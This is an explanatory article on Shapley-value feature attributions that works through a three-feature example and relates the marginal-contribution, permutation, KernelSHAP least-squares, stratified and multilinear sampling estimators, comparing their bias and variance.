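# How sampling-based estimators of Shapley values relate: semivalue, KernelSHAP and least-squares methods

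## The Shapley value and why it is estimated by sampling

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. Machine-learning researchers use it to explain predictions. They treat a model's input features as the participants and its output as the proceeds, so a feature's share measures how much it contributed to the output. The best-known tool of this kind is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

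For most models with more than a couple of dozen features, exact Shapley values are impractical to compute, so people usually estimate them from a sample of feature subsets. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, counted 24 distinct algorithms for computing Shapley explanations, some for particular kinds of model and some for any model.

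### From a prediction to a game

A cooperative game consists of a set N of d players and a value function v that assigns a number to every subset S of N. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the players are a company's employees, and v(S) is the profit on a day when only the employees in S come to work. Given the profit for every possible subset, the task is to decide how much credit each employee deserves.

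A machine-learning model is not yet a game, because it needs a value for every feature and cannot run on a subset. Someone has to decide what the output is when some features are missing. The simplest decision is to fill each gap with a fixed baseline value. Take a small model with three features,

f(x) = 6x₁ + 3x₂ + 6x₁x₂ + 3x₁x₂x₃,

and the input (1, 1, 1), for which the prediction is 18. With zero as the baseline, v(S) is the output when the features in S equal 1 and the rest equal 0. Writing v(12) for the value of the subset {1, 2}, the eight values are:

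| S | empty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 23 | 123 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(S) | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 15 | 6 | 3 | 18 |

A baseline of zero is convenient but often bad. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model with height, weight and gender as its features. For a male subject, the gender feature's share is zero if the data code male as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model that codes male as 1.

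Two other ways of removing features are more common. The marginal approach averages the model's output over replacement values from many rows of the data, ignoring any dependence between the present and absent features. The conditional approach averages only over replacements that are plausible given the present features, and the results can be very different. Suppose every feature in the small model is 0 or 1, and features 1 and 2 always agree in the data. Then x₁ = 1 implies x₂ = 1, so the conditional v(1) is at least 15, compared with 6 under the zero baseline.

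Researchers disagree about which approach is right. Conditional values spread credit among correlated features, including ones the model never uses. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that did not take body mass index as an input. Conditional Shapley values still gave that feature high importance because it correlates with inputs such as arm circumference. Whether that is a defect depends on whether the user wants to know what information the prediction reflects or how the model computes it. In *Explaining by Removing* (2020), Covert, Lundberg and Lee treat the removal of features as one of three choices behind an explanation. The other two are which model behaviour to study, such as a single prediction or the loss over a whole dataset, and how to summarise each feature's influence.

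Estimating Shapley values is a separate problem from choosing the value function v. Any v has definite Shapley values, and an estimator's error is its distance from them, whether or not v is a sensible choice. Marginal and conditional value functions are themselves averages that a program has to approximate, which adds another error. The comparison of estimators here excludes that error by holding v fixed and treating every v(S) as exact.

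### The Shapley formula and its axioms

The marginal contribution of feature i to a subset S is the change in v when i joins, v(S with i) − v(S). In the small model, feature 1 contributes 6 when it joins the empty set, 12 when it joins feature 2, 6 when it joins feature 3, and 15 when it joins both. There are four answers to the question of what feature 1 is worth, and the Shapley value is a particular weighted average of them:

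φᵢ = sum over all subsets S without i of [s! (d − s − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where s is the size of S. The weight looks odd but has a simple reading. Every size from 0 to d − 1 gets the same total weight, 1/d, and the subsets of one size share it equally. (It is also the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.) With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair.

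Why this average and no other? The usual defence is axiomatic. In lecture form, Covert and Lee (2022), in *Shapley values*, list four conditions on a rule for sharing credit:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N) − v(empty).
- Symmetry: two features that always contribute the same amount, whichever others are present, get equal shares.
- Null player: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs.

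The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Shapley needed only three, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics reproduces in its article *Shapley value*. His first combines the efficiency and null player axioms. Under it, if the players outside some group T never affect the value, the members of T together receive exactly v(T) and the other players receive nothing.

The axioms apply to the game, but a reader can easily mistake them for statements about the model. Although the mortality model ignores body mass index, that feature is not a null player in the conditional game, so giving it credit does not violate any axiom.

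Linearity matters most for estimation. It makes each φᵢ a sum of the numbers v(S) with coefficients that depend only on d, the size of S and whether S contains i, so all the coefficients are known before anyone runs the model.

### The worked example

Applying the formula to the three-feature game takes twelve marginal contributions, four for each feature.

| Feature | Joins the empty set (weight 1/3) | Joins one other feature (weight 1/6 each) | Joins both others (weight 1/3) | Shapley value |
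|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 with feature 2, 6 with feature 3 | 15 | 2 + 2 + 1 + 5 = 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 with feature 1, 3 with feature 3 | 12 | 1 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 4 = 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 with feature 1, 0 with feature 2 | 3 | 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |

The shares sum to 18, as efficiency requires.

Feature 3 adds nothing until both of the other features are present, and then it adds 3. That 3 is an interaction, a value that belongs to a group of features but not to any smaller group within it. Game theorists call it the group's Harsanyi dividend. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) gives it as the sum of v over all subsets of the group, with a plus sign when the number of members missing from the subset is even and a minus sign when it is odd. The dividend of features 1 and 2 is 15 − 6 − 3 + 0 = 6, and that of all three features is 18 − 15 − 6 − 3 + 6 + 3 + 0 − 0 = 3. The other two pairs have a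 dividend of 0. These dividends equal the coefficients of the product terms in f because the inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0.

The Shapley value splits each group's dividend equally among the features in that group. Feature 1 gets its own dividend of 6, half of the 6 for the pair of features 1 and 2, and a third of the 3 for the triple, for a total of 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. Feature 2 gets 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, and feature 3 gets only its third of the triple's dividend, which is 1.

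Interactions also make estimation hard. A marginal contribution of feature i is the sum of i's own term and its interactions with the features already present; *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) gives the identity in general form. If the small model had no product terms, feature 1 would add the same amount to every subset, and a single marginal contribution would equal its Shapley value. With the product terms, the amount it adds depends on the subset.

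### Semivalues

Weights other than Shapley's are possible. In *Value theory without efficiency* (1981), Dubey, Neyman and Weber dropped the efficiency axiom to study rules that describe a player's prospects in a game. These rules, which they called semivalues, do not divide a total among the players, so the values need not add up to a fixed amount. Dubey, Neyman and Weber had already proved the main result for a fixed set of players in a 1979 discussion paper of the same title, showing that the semivalues are exactly the weighted averages of marginal contributions whose weights are non-negative, sum to 1 and depend only on the size of the subset. The Shapley value is the only semivalue that is also efficient.

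The Banzhaf value, another member of the family, gives all subsets equal weight. In the three-feature game each weight is 1/4, and the Banzhaf values are 9.75, 6.75 and 0.75. They rank the features in the same order as the Shapley values, but their sum, 17.25, is 0.75 lower. This difference is harmless for some purposes. In *Adalina*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) consider efficiency clearly unnecessary in certain machine-learning applications, and they design their estimator for the whole family.

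*Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) uses "semivalue" for the Shapley formula itself, the weighted sum of marginal contributions, and cites Dubey and colleagues for the name. The Shapley value is a semivalue, so this is not wrong, but it can be confusing because the paper uses the word to distinguish this formula from other ways of writing the Shapley value, not to refer to a larger family.

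### The cost of an exact answer

The formula needs v for every subset of the d features, and there are 2^d subsets. Zhang and colleagues tested their methods on three tabular datasets: census records with 12 features, online news articles with 60, and company bankruptcies with 96. These have 4,096, about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ and about 7.9 × 10²⁸ subsets, respectively. At a million evaluations of v per second, the census case would take four milliseconds, the news case about 36,500 years, and the bankruptcy case about 2.5 quadrillion years. Each evaluation may also take many runs of the model. If v(S) is an average over 100 rows of background data, even the census case takes 409,600 runs for each prediction.

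Computing Shapley values exactly is NP-hard, so no algorithm is likely to avoid exponential running time on every game. *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) mentions that exact computation is intractable even for weighted majority games, where a coalition wins if its members' votes pass a threshold. Some games have structure that makes exact computation fast. For a linear model with the marginal or baseline value function, φᵢ is the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average over the baselines. Fast exact algorithms also exist for decision trees and tree ensembles. For games without such structure, Covert and Lee put the practical limit at roughly 20 features, or about a million subsets.

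Beyond that limit, the natural approach is to evaluate v on m subsets, with m far below 2^d, and estimate the shares from the results. Shapley described a way to approximate the Shapley value by random sampling in 1960, not long after he introduced it.

### Bias, variance and mean squared error

An estimate based on random subsets changes from run to run, so its quality depends on how it behaves over many runs. The bias of an estimator is the difference between its average over all possible runs and the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance of a run from that average. The mean squared error is the average squared distance of a run from the true value, and it equals the variance plus the square of the bias. With d features, these distances are between whole vectors of shares, so the variance, squared bias and mean squared error are each sums over the features. *Improving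 KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2021) splits the error this way and labels the squared term "bias".

Two crude estimators of feature 1's share, whose true value is 10, show how bias and variance trade off. The first picks a subset at random, with the Shapley weights as probabilities, and returns feature 1's marginal contribution to it. This contribution is 6 with probability 1/2, 12 with probability 1/6 and 15 with probability 1/3, so the estimator has a mean of 10, zero bias and a variance of 17. The second always returns the contribution to the empty set, which is 6, so it has zero variance, a bias of −4 and a mean squared error of 16. On a single draw, the second has a slightly lower error. Averaging 100 independent draws reduces the first estimator's mean squared error to 0.17 and leaves the second's at 16.

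A biased estimator need not be as bad as that one. If its bias and variance both shrink to zero as the sample grows, it converges to the true value, and statisticians call it consistent. A consistent estimator with a little bias and a small variance can easily be more accurate than an unbiased one at any practical sample size.

Every sampling method for Shapley values estimates the same linear function of the same unknown numbers v(S). Zhang and colleagues concluded that the existing methods do not differ significantly, and that all of them apply a linear transformation to randomly summed subset values. But when Chen and colleagues gave several estimators the same number of samples, the errors differed, and the most accurate method varied by dataset. Are the estimators the same method in different notation, and if so, why do their errors differ?

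## Three exact formulas for the same value

Sampling methods for Shapley values start from three exact formulas: a weighted sum of marginal contributions, an average over all the orders in which the features could join (used in permutation sampling), and a weighted least-squares problem (used in KernelSHAP). All three give the same values for every game, which can be proved with some counting and a little matrix algebra.

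### Averaging over orderings

Suppose the features join one at a time, and each receives the change in v at the moment it joins. The shares then depend on the order. In the three-feature game there are six orders:

| Order | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
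| 3, 2, 1 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 10 | 7 | 1 |

The averages are the Shapley values. Every row sums to 18 because its steps go from v(empty) to v(N) whatever the order, so any average of rows is also efficient.

The average over orders equals the weighted sum because feature i's contribution in an order depends only on which features come before it. Let S be a subset of size s that does not contain i. The features before i are exactly those in S when the order starts with the s members of S in any arrangement, continues with i, and ends with the other d − s − 1 features in any arrangement. There are s! (d − s − 1)! such orders out of d!, and this fraction is the weight of S in the Shapley formula. For feature 1 and S = {2, 3}, the orders are 2, 3, 1 and 3, 2, 1, so the contribution of 15 has weight 2/6. Only one order puts feature 2 alone before feature 1, so the contribution of 12 has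 weight 1/6.

### The least-squares problem

The least-squares formula comes from a different idea. An additive function gives every feature j a fixed number φⱼ and predicts v(S) as v(empty) plus the numbers of the features in S. It cannot reproduce a game with interactions, but one can look for the additive function that comes closest. The Shapley values are the numbers that minimise

sum over S of w(s) × [v(S) − v(empty) − sum over j in S of φⱼ]²

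subject to φ₁ + … + φ_d = v(N) − v(empty).

Here S runs over all subsets except the empty set and N, and the weights are the Shapley kernel,

w(s) = (d − 1) / [C(d,s) s (d − s)],

where C(d,s) is the number of subsets of size s. The kernel favours very small and very large subsets. With ten features, a subset of one feature weighs 70 times as much as a subset of five. For the empty set and N the formula would divide by zero. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat those two weights as infinite, which forces the fit to be exact there and so amounts to the constraint.

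With three features the kernel is flat, with a weight of 1/3 on each of the six subsets. The fit in the worked game looks like this:

| S | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(S) | 6 | 3 | 0 | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Additive fit with 10, 7, 1 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 17 | 11 | 8 |
| Gap | −4 | −4 | −1 | −2 | −5 | −5 |

The weighted sum of squared gaps is 29, and no other three numbers that add up to 18 achieve less.

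The proof begins with the Lagrangian, which attaches the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ. Set v(empty) = 0 for now. This costs nothing, since subtracting one number from every v(S) leaves all the marginal contributions alone. Then

L = sum over S of w(s) × [v(S) − sum over j in S of φⱼ]² + λ [φ₁ + … + φ_d − v(N)].

At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each φᵢ is zero. Only subsets that contain i involve φᵢ, so the condition is

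sum over S containing i of w(s) × [v(S) − sum over j in S of φⱼ] = λ/2.

The right-hand side is the same for every feature. For each of the three features in the table, the gaps of the subsets that contain it add up to −11. Zhang, van den Brink and colleagues, in *Individual weighted excess and least square values*, use this property to characterise least-squares solutions in general. The solution is the one division of v(N) that leaves every player with the same weighted total of gaps.

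To separate the part that depends on v, let uᵢ be the kernel-weighted sum of v(S) over the subsets S that contain i. The condition becomes Mφ = u − λ/2, where λ/2 is subtracted from every entry of u and Mᵢⱼ is the total kernel weight of the subsets that contain both i and j.

The off-diagonal entries of M all have the same value, b, because the weights depend only on size. A diagonal entry is the total weight of all subsets containing i. Pick any other feature j. The subsets that contain both features have total weight b, so the diagonal exceeds b by the weight of the subsets that contain i and lack j. There are C(d−2, s−1) of those at size s. The Shapley kernel has an equivalent form that suits this count exactly:

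w(s) = 1 / [d C(d−2, s−1)].

*Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) uses the kernel in this form, apart from the constant 1/d. Each size from 1 to d − 1 therefore contributes 1/d to the difference, so a = (d − 1)/d and M = aI + bJ, where I is the identity matrix and J is the d-by-d matrix of ones. Musco and Witter leave the factor d − 1 out of the kernel in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), so the same count gives a = 1/d.

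Since J times J is dJ, the inverse of aI + bJ is (1/a) [I − bJ/(a + db)], as multiplying the two matrices confirms. In the worked game, M has 1 on the diagonal and 1/3 elsewhere, so its inverse has 1.2 on the diagonal and −0.3 elsewhere.

The constraint makes the solution simpler still. Every entry of Jφ is the sum of the shares, v(N), so the term bJφ adds the same amount to every equation, as λ/2 does. It follows that aφᵢ equals uᵢ minus a constant that is common to all features, and the constraint fixes that constant:

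φᵢ = (uᵢ − average of the u's) / a + v(N)/d.

Putting in a = (d − 1)/d and bringing back v(empty) gives the closed form

φ = [(dI − J)/(d − 1)] u + [v(N) − v(empty)]/d,

where the last term goes to every feature. There is no need to subtract v(empty) inside u. Doing so would change all the u's by the same amount, and dI − J turns a column of equal numbers into zeros. Zhang and colleagues derive the same closed form and build their unified formula for estimators on it.

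In the worked game, u is (9, 7, 3), with a sum of 19. Feature 1 gets (3 × 9 − 19)/2 + 6 = 10, feature 2 gets (21 − 19)/2 + 6 = 7, and feature 3 gets (9 − 19)/2 + 6 = 1. Without the constraint, the inverse matrix applied to u gives 7.8, 4.8 and −1.2, which add up to 11.4 instead of 18. The constrained solution splits the missing 6.6 equally, adding 2.2 to each.

### One weighted sum over subsets

It remains to show that the closed form is the Shapley formula. Row i of (dI − J)u is d times uᵢ minus the sum of all the u's. A subset S enters that sum once for each of its s members. The coefficient of v(S) in φᵢ is therefore (d − s) w(s)/(d − 1) if S contains i, and −s w(s)/(d − 1) if it does not. With the kernel written out, this is

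φᵢ = sum over S with i of v(S) / [C(d,s) s] − sum over S without i of v(S) / [C(d,s) (d − s)] + [v(N) − v(empty)]/d,

where both sums again leave out the empty set and N.

The marginal-contribution formula contains the same terms in a different order. A subset S that contains i appears once, as the subset that i has just joined, with coefficient (s − 1)! (d − s)!/d! = 1/[C(d,s) s]. A subset that lacks i appears once, as the subset that i is about to join, with coefficient −s! (d − s − 1)!/d! = −1/[C(d,s) (d − s)]. N and the empty set have coefficients 1/d and −1/d. All the coefficients match, which completes the proof.

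For feature 1 in the worked game, the coefficients are 1/3 for {1}, 1/6 for {1, 2} and {1, 3}, −1/6 for {2} and {3}, and −1/3 for {2, 3}. The weighted sum is (12 + 15 + 6 − 3 − 0 − 6)/6 = 4, and adding the full set's term, 18/3 = 6, gives a Shapley value of 10.

At each size from 1 to d − 1, the subsets that contain i have total weight 1/d, and so do the subsets that do not. The formula therefore takes the average value of the subsets with i and subtracts the average value of those without i at each size, much as a controlled experiment compares treated and untreated groups. It adds these differences to v(N) − v(empty) and divides by d. For feature 1, the difference is 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 among single features and 10.5 − 3 = 7.5 among pairs, so its share is (4.5 + 7.5 + 18)/3 = 10.

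*Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) also gives a proof without the matrix inverse. The Shapley value and the least-squares solution are both linear in v, and every game is a weighted sum of games that equal 1 on one subset and 0 on all the others. If they agree on those 2^d games, they agree on every game. The Shapley values of such a game are the coefficients of its one subset in the Shapley formula's weighted sum.

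In this form, a single evaluation of v affects every feature's share, while a marginal contribution requires two evaluations and affects only one feature's share.

### Where the least-squares formula came from

Game theorists knew the least-squares problem long before anyone used it to explain models. According to *The Least Square Values and the Shapley Value for Cooperative TU Games*, M. Keane had defined and solved a weighted version by 1968. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2016) traces the later history. Hammer and Holzman studied the equal-weight case as a problem of approximating functions of yes-or-no variables. In 1988, Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau published the solution for any positive weights that depend only on subset size, and showed that one choice of weights gives the Shapley value.

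In *The Least Square Prenucleolus and the Least Square Nucleolus* (1996), Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo minimised the variance of the gaps with equal weights, on the view that all coalitions matter equally. In *The Family of Least Square Values for Transferable Utility Games* (1998), they let the weights vary with coalition size and named the family. Minimising the weighted variance, which subtracts the average gap before squaring, gives the same solution as minimising the weighted sum of squared gaps. Once the shares add up to v(N), the gaps of all subsets of one size have a fixed total, so subtracting a constant from every gap changes the objective only by a constant.

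Lundberg and Lee came to the formula from machine learning. LIME, an earlier method, explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to the outputs around it, with weights that its designers chose heuristically. Lundberg and Lee derived the kernel by asking which weights would make such a fit return the Shapley values. They note in a footnote that they discovered the parallel formulation in econometrics while preparing the manuscript.

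A NIPS reviewer praised their method but called the proof in the supplement "incomplete and hastily written". Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, also judged the proof incomplete and wrote out a full one. He also gave a counterexample to their claim that the symmetry axiom is redundant in characterising Shapley values for models. The derivation above relies on neither the original proof nor that claim.

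Misprints are common in the original papers, so the weights are worth checking. The formula in Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem applies the weight for a subset without i to a subset that includes i, so it requires the factorial of −1 when the subset is N. An earlier formula in the same paper is correct. Faigle and Grabisch give the Shapley weight as C(d−2, s−1) instead of its reciprocal. With three features the error has no effect, because both are 1.

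### Other kernels

The derivation used the Shapley kernel only to compute a. With other weights p(s), the matrix still has the form aI + bJ, where a is the sum of C(d−2, s−1) p(s) over the sizes s, and the solution is still (uᵢ − average)/a plus an equal share of the total. Each choice of positive weights therefore defines a value that is efficient, symmetric and linear. Ruiz and colleagues also proved that every value with those three properties has the form of the single weighted sum, with some constant for each size in place of 1/C(d,s).

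Only the null player axiom singles out the Shapley kernel. If the small model has a fourth feature that it ignores, the Shapley values are 10, 7, 1 and 0. With four features the Shapley kernel is no longer uniform, and its weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 for coalitions of size one, two and three. Equal weights under the same constraint give about 9.94, 6.94, 0.94 and 0.19. The ignored feature's value, exactly 3/16, comes entirely from the interaction among the other three.

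Hammer and Holzman proved that without the constraint, a least-squares fit with equal weights on all subsets and a free constant yields the Banzhaf value. In the three-feature game, the best additive function has a constant of −2.25 and the Banzhaf values 9.75, 6.75 and 0.75 as its coefficients. Fixing the constant at v(empty) = 0 changes the coefficients to 8.625, 5.625 and −0.375.

Lundberg and Lee point out that a fit with LIME's weights does not recover the Shapley values, so the attributions can fail to add up to the prediction or can fall when a feature's contribution rises.

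Faigle and Grabisch prove that every linear value solves some least-squares problem with linear constraints, and that every such problem yields a linear value, so being the solution of one is not very special. The first half is almost trivial, because any value solves the problem of finding the vector closest to it. The Shapley kernel is more interesting because its least-squares problem fits v itself, which a program can evaluate subset by subset. Faigle and Grabisch also correct a claim by Ruiz and colleagues that the constrained problem has a unique solution for any weights. The solution is unique when a is positive, even if some weights are negative. If a is zero, the equations no longer determine φ, and if a is negative, there is no minimum.

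### Equal formulas and unequal errors

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) stress in *Shapley Values: Paired-Sampling Approximations* that the marginal, ordering and least-squares formulas are equally demanding to compute in full when d is large.

The formulas are also guaranteed to agree only when every term is included. Adding 100 to every value in the three-feature game, including v(empty), changes no marginal contribution, so feature 1 is still worth 10, and a single marginal contribution drawn with the Shapley weights still has a variance of 17. We can instead estimate feature 1's share from the weighted sum over subsets by drawing one of the six subsets at random, multiplying its term by 6, and adding 6 for the last part of the formula. This estimate is also right on average, but its variance rises from 59 to 22,059 when 100 is added to every value, because the added constant cancels only when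 all six terms are summed.

Similar gaps occur in practice. Musco and Witter note that sampling the positive and negative halves of the Shapley formula separately lets each evaluation be used for many features, but tends to work poorly because each half has a high variance. Covert and Lee compared two estimators built on the same least-squares problem and found that, on a German credit dataset, one needed more than 1,200 times as many samples as the other to reach the same error.

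## Sampling marginal contributions and feature orderings

The Shapley value of feature i is a weighted average of its marginal contributions, so the most direct estimator samples contributions with probabilities equal to the Shapley weights and averages them. One way to do this is to pick a subset size from 0 to d − 1, all equally likely, and then a random subset of that size from the other features. Another is to shuffle all d features and take the ones that come before feature i. Both methods sample subsets from the same distribution.

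### Separate draws for each feature

*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) uses shuffling to explain the predictions of classifiers. Its algorithm handles one feature at a time, with new shuffles for each. For each draw, it shuffles the features, runs the model with and without feature i, and adds the difference to a running total. It fills the missing features from a new random data point on each draw, so a single run estimates the average over data that defines v(S).

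After n draws, the estimate is the mean of n independent contributions. It is unbiased, and its variance is σᵢ²/n, where

σᵢ² = sum over all subsets S without i of [s! (d − s − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]² − φᵢ²

is the variance of a single draw. In the three-feature game, σᵢ² is 17 for feature 1, 17 for feature 2 and 2 for feature 3.

The formula also gives the number of draws needed for a given accuracy. Class probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a contribution lies between −1 and 1 and σᵢ² cannot exceed 1. In that worst case, Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculate that about 65,000 draws per feature, or 130,000 model runs, put 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the truth, however many features there are. Across 23 datasets and eight kinds of model, the largest variance they measured for any one feature was 0.44.

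Their calculation treats the average of the draws as normally distributed, which is exact only in the limit of infinitely many draws. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, objected to this step in earlier work and used inequalities that hold for any finite sample. Suppose we want feature 1's estimate to be within 1 of its true value, 10, with 95% probability. The normal approximation requires 66 draws. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the contributions (6 to 15), requires 150, and Chebyshev's, which uses only their variance, requires 340.

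### One ordering for every feature

A single random ordering gives a marginal contribution for every feature, so drawing a new ordering for each feature is wasteful. Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009) analysed permutation sampling, which uses all of these contributions, in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*. The method draws random orderings with replacement, adds the features one at a time in each, and averages each feature's contributions. Shapley's earlier sampling work with Mann, in 1960, dealt with the United States Electoral College.

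*Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) describes how to reuse evaluations within an ordering. The program evaluates v(empty), then evaluates v again after adding each feature. Every value except the first and last is used twice, as the "after" value for one feature and the "before" value for the next. One ordering therefore gives d contributions from d + 1 evaluations, whereas sampling the contributions separately would take 2d.

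Once v(empty) and v(N) are stored, sampling an ordering takes exactly half as many new evaluations, on average, as drawing a separate subset for each feature. An ordering needs d − 1, because every ordering shares the two stored values. The separate draws need 2(d − 1) on average. Each draw uses two values, but the subset is empty with probability 1/d and contains all the other features with probability 1/d, and in either case one of the two values is already stored.

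In the three-feature game each ordering needs two new evaluations:

| Order | New evaluations | Shares of features 1, 2, 3 | Squared distance from (10, 7, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | v(1), v(12) | 6, 9, 3 | 24 |
| 1, 3, 2 | v(1), v(13) | 6, 12, 0 | 42 |
| 2, 1, 3 | v(2), v(12) | 12, 3, 3 | 24 |
| 2, 3, 1 | v(2), v(23) | 15, 3, 0 | 42 |
| 3, 1, 2 | v(3), v(13) | 6, 12, 0 | 42 |
| 3, 2, 1 | v(3), v(23) | 15, 3, 0 | 42 |

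The squared distances average 36, which is the total variance of one ordering (17 + 17 + 2). With 100 evaluations beyond v(empty) and v(N), permutation sampling covers 50 orderings and has a total variance of 36/50 = 0.72. Separate draws cover about 25 rounds and have a total variance of about 1.44.

Averages over orderings always add up to v(N) − v(empty), unlike averages of separate draws. This fixed sum ties the errors together but does not make any single share more accurate. An ordering that gives feature 1 too much usually gives feature 2 too little, and the covariance of their shares is −16. The difference between the two shares, which decides how they rank, therefore has a variance of 17 + 17 + 32 = 66 per ordering. A round of separate draws gives a variance of 34 but takes twice as many evaluations of v. With the same number of evaluations, two orderings give a variance of 33, so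 orderings lose nearly all of their advantage over separate draws.

Mayer and Wüthrich prove that if the features fall into groups that do not interact with one another, a single ordering also gives each group its correct total. If the small model had a fourth feature that always added 5, every ordering would give that feature exactly 5, and sampling error would affect only how the remaining 18 is divided among the other three.

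### Why only differences matter

σᵢ² depends on v only through the differences between v(S with i) and v(S), so whatever the two values have in common cancels before averaging. Adding a constant to v therefore leaves σᵢ² unchanged, and so can adding a term that varies with the features. For example, adding 100x₁ to the small model raises every contribution of feature 1 by 100 and leaves the other contributions unchanged, so the total variance of an ordering is still 36.

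The remaining variance comes from interactions. Feature 1's marginal contribution includes the pair's term of 6, shared with feature 2, in half of all orderings, and the triple's term of 3 in a third. These terms contribute 9 and 2 to the variance of 17, and the other 6 comes from their correlation, since the triple's term appears only when the pair's does. Mitchell and colleagues left linear models out of their experiments because one ordering already gives the exact answer for them.

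With m evaluations in total, including v(empty) and v(N), there are (m − 2)/(d − 1) orderings, so the variance of feature i's estimate is

(d − 1) σᵢ² / (m − 2).

Despite the factor d − 1, accuracy often does not worsen in proportion to the number of features, because σᵢ² tends to shrink as d grows. If v runs from 0 to 1 and never falls when a feature is added, the contributions in each ordering are non-negative and sum to 1. Their squares therefore sum to at most 1, and so do the variances of the d features. The average σᵢ² is then at most 1/d, which offsets the factor d − 1.

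Real models do not have to be monotone, but Štrumbelj and Kononenko's measurements show a similar pattern. For the hardest model on each dataset, the sum of the variances over all features was between 0.14 and 1.62, although the datasets had from 4 to 279 features. The sum was 0.28 for the dataset with 279 features. The largest sum, 1.62, was for an artificial problem with six features, in which the class is 1 when exactly two features equal 1.

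### Stratifying by subset size

Some of the variance comes from mixing subsets of different sizes. Maleki and colleagues proposed separating them. Since every size has the same total weight in the Shapley formula, an estimator can sample each size on its own and average the results. Statisticians call this stratified sampling, and the groups strata. For feature 1 the strata are:

| Size of S | Contributions | Mean | Variance |
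|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 12, 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Differences between coalition sizes account for 14 of the 17 units of variance, and stratifying by size removes that part. The average of three ordinary draws has a variance of 17/3, or about 5.7, while the average of one draw from each size has a variance of 9/9 = 1.

The best way to divide draws among the sizes is in proportion to the standard deviation within each stratum, which in the table means giving every spare draw to size 1. The standard deviations aren't known in advance, so Maleki and colleagues assumed that v(S) lies between two multiples of the size of S, which lets contributions vary more at larger sizes. They allocate draws to size s in proportion to (s + 1)^(2/3). For feature 1, nine draws would split into two, three and four for sizes 0, 1 and 2. The four draws at size 2 add no more information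 than one would, since the only subset of that size is {2, 3} and every draw returns 15.

In *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling* (2017), Castro and colleagues used the optimal allocation and reported a gain over their earlier method of around 30% on average and more than 80% in the best case. The survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a variant by Burgess and colleagues, who choose the draws to minimise a statistical bound on the remaining uncertainty.

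Stratification needs many initial draws. There are d strata for each of d features, so two draws per stratum come to 2d². In Mitchell and colleagues' experiments, the census data have 107 columns after preprocessing, which requires 22,898 draws. They dropped the method for that dataset and for another with 90 columns. Stratified contributions also do not share evaluations as neighbouring steps of an ordering do, so the estimator loses the factor-of-two saving that sharing provides.

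### Sampling through the multilinear extension

In 1972, Guillermo Owen found another way to separate small subsets from large ones. Suppose each feature other than i joins a subset independently with probability q, and let eᵢ(q) be feature i's expected contribution to that subset. The Shapley value is the average of eᵢ(q) over all q from 0 to 1. In the three-feature game, feature 2 is present with probability q and both other features with probability q², so e₁(q) = 6 + 6q + 3q², and the average is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. At q = 1/2, e₁(q) is 9.75, which is the Banzhaf value.

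*A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (Okhrati and Lipani, 2020) steps through a grid of values of q and draws a couple of subsets at each. Its estimates had lower variance than those from Castro's permutation sampling on the two datasets tested. The grid introduces a small bias. With only q = 0, 1/2 and 1, the trapezoid rule, which Mitchell and colleagues use, gives 10.125 for feature 1 even if every e₁(q) is exact. The algorithm printed in Okhrati and Lipani's paper sums over Q + 1 grid points but divides by Q, which overstates the value of a feature that always contributes the same amount by a factor of 1 + 1/Q.

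### Using every evaluation for every feature

Permutation sampling uses each value of v for at most two features, which can waste a lot of information. The three orderings 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2 together visit every subset of the features, so the sampled values are enough to compute the Shapley values exactly. But averaging the marginal contributions from these orderings gives 9, 8 and 1 instead of 10, 7 and 1. For example, v(13) = 6 enters only through the steps from {3} to {1, 3} and from {1, 3} to N. The average never uses v(13) − v(1), although that difference is a marginal contribution of feature 3.

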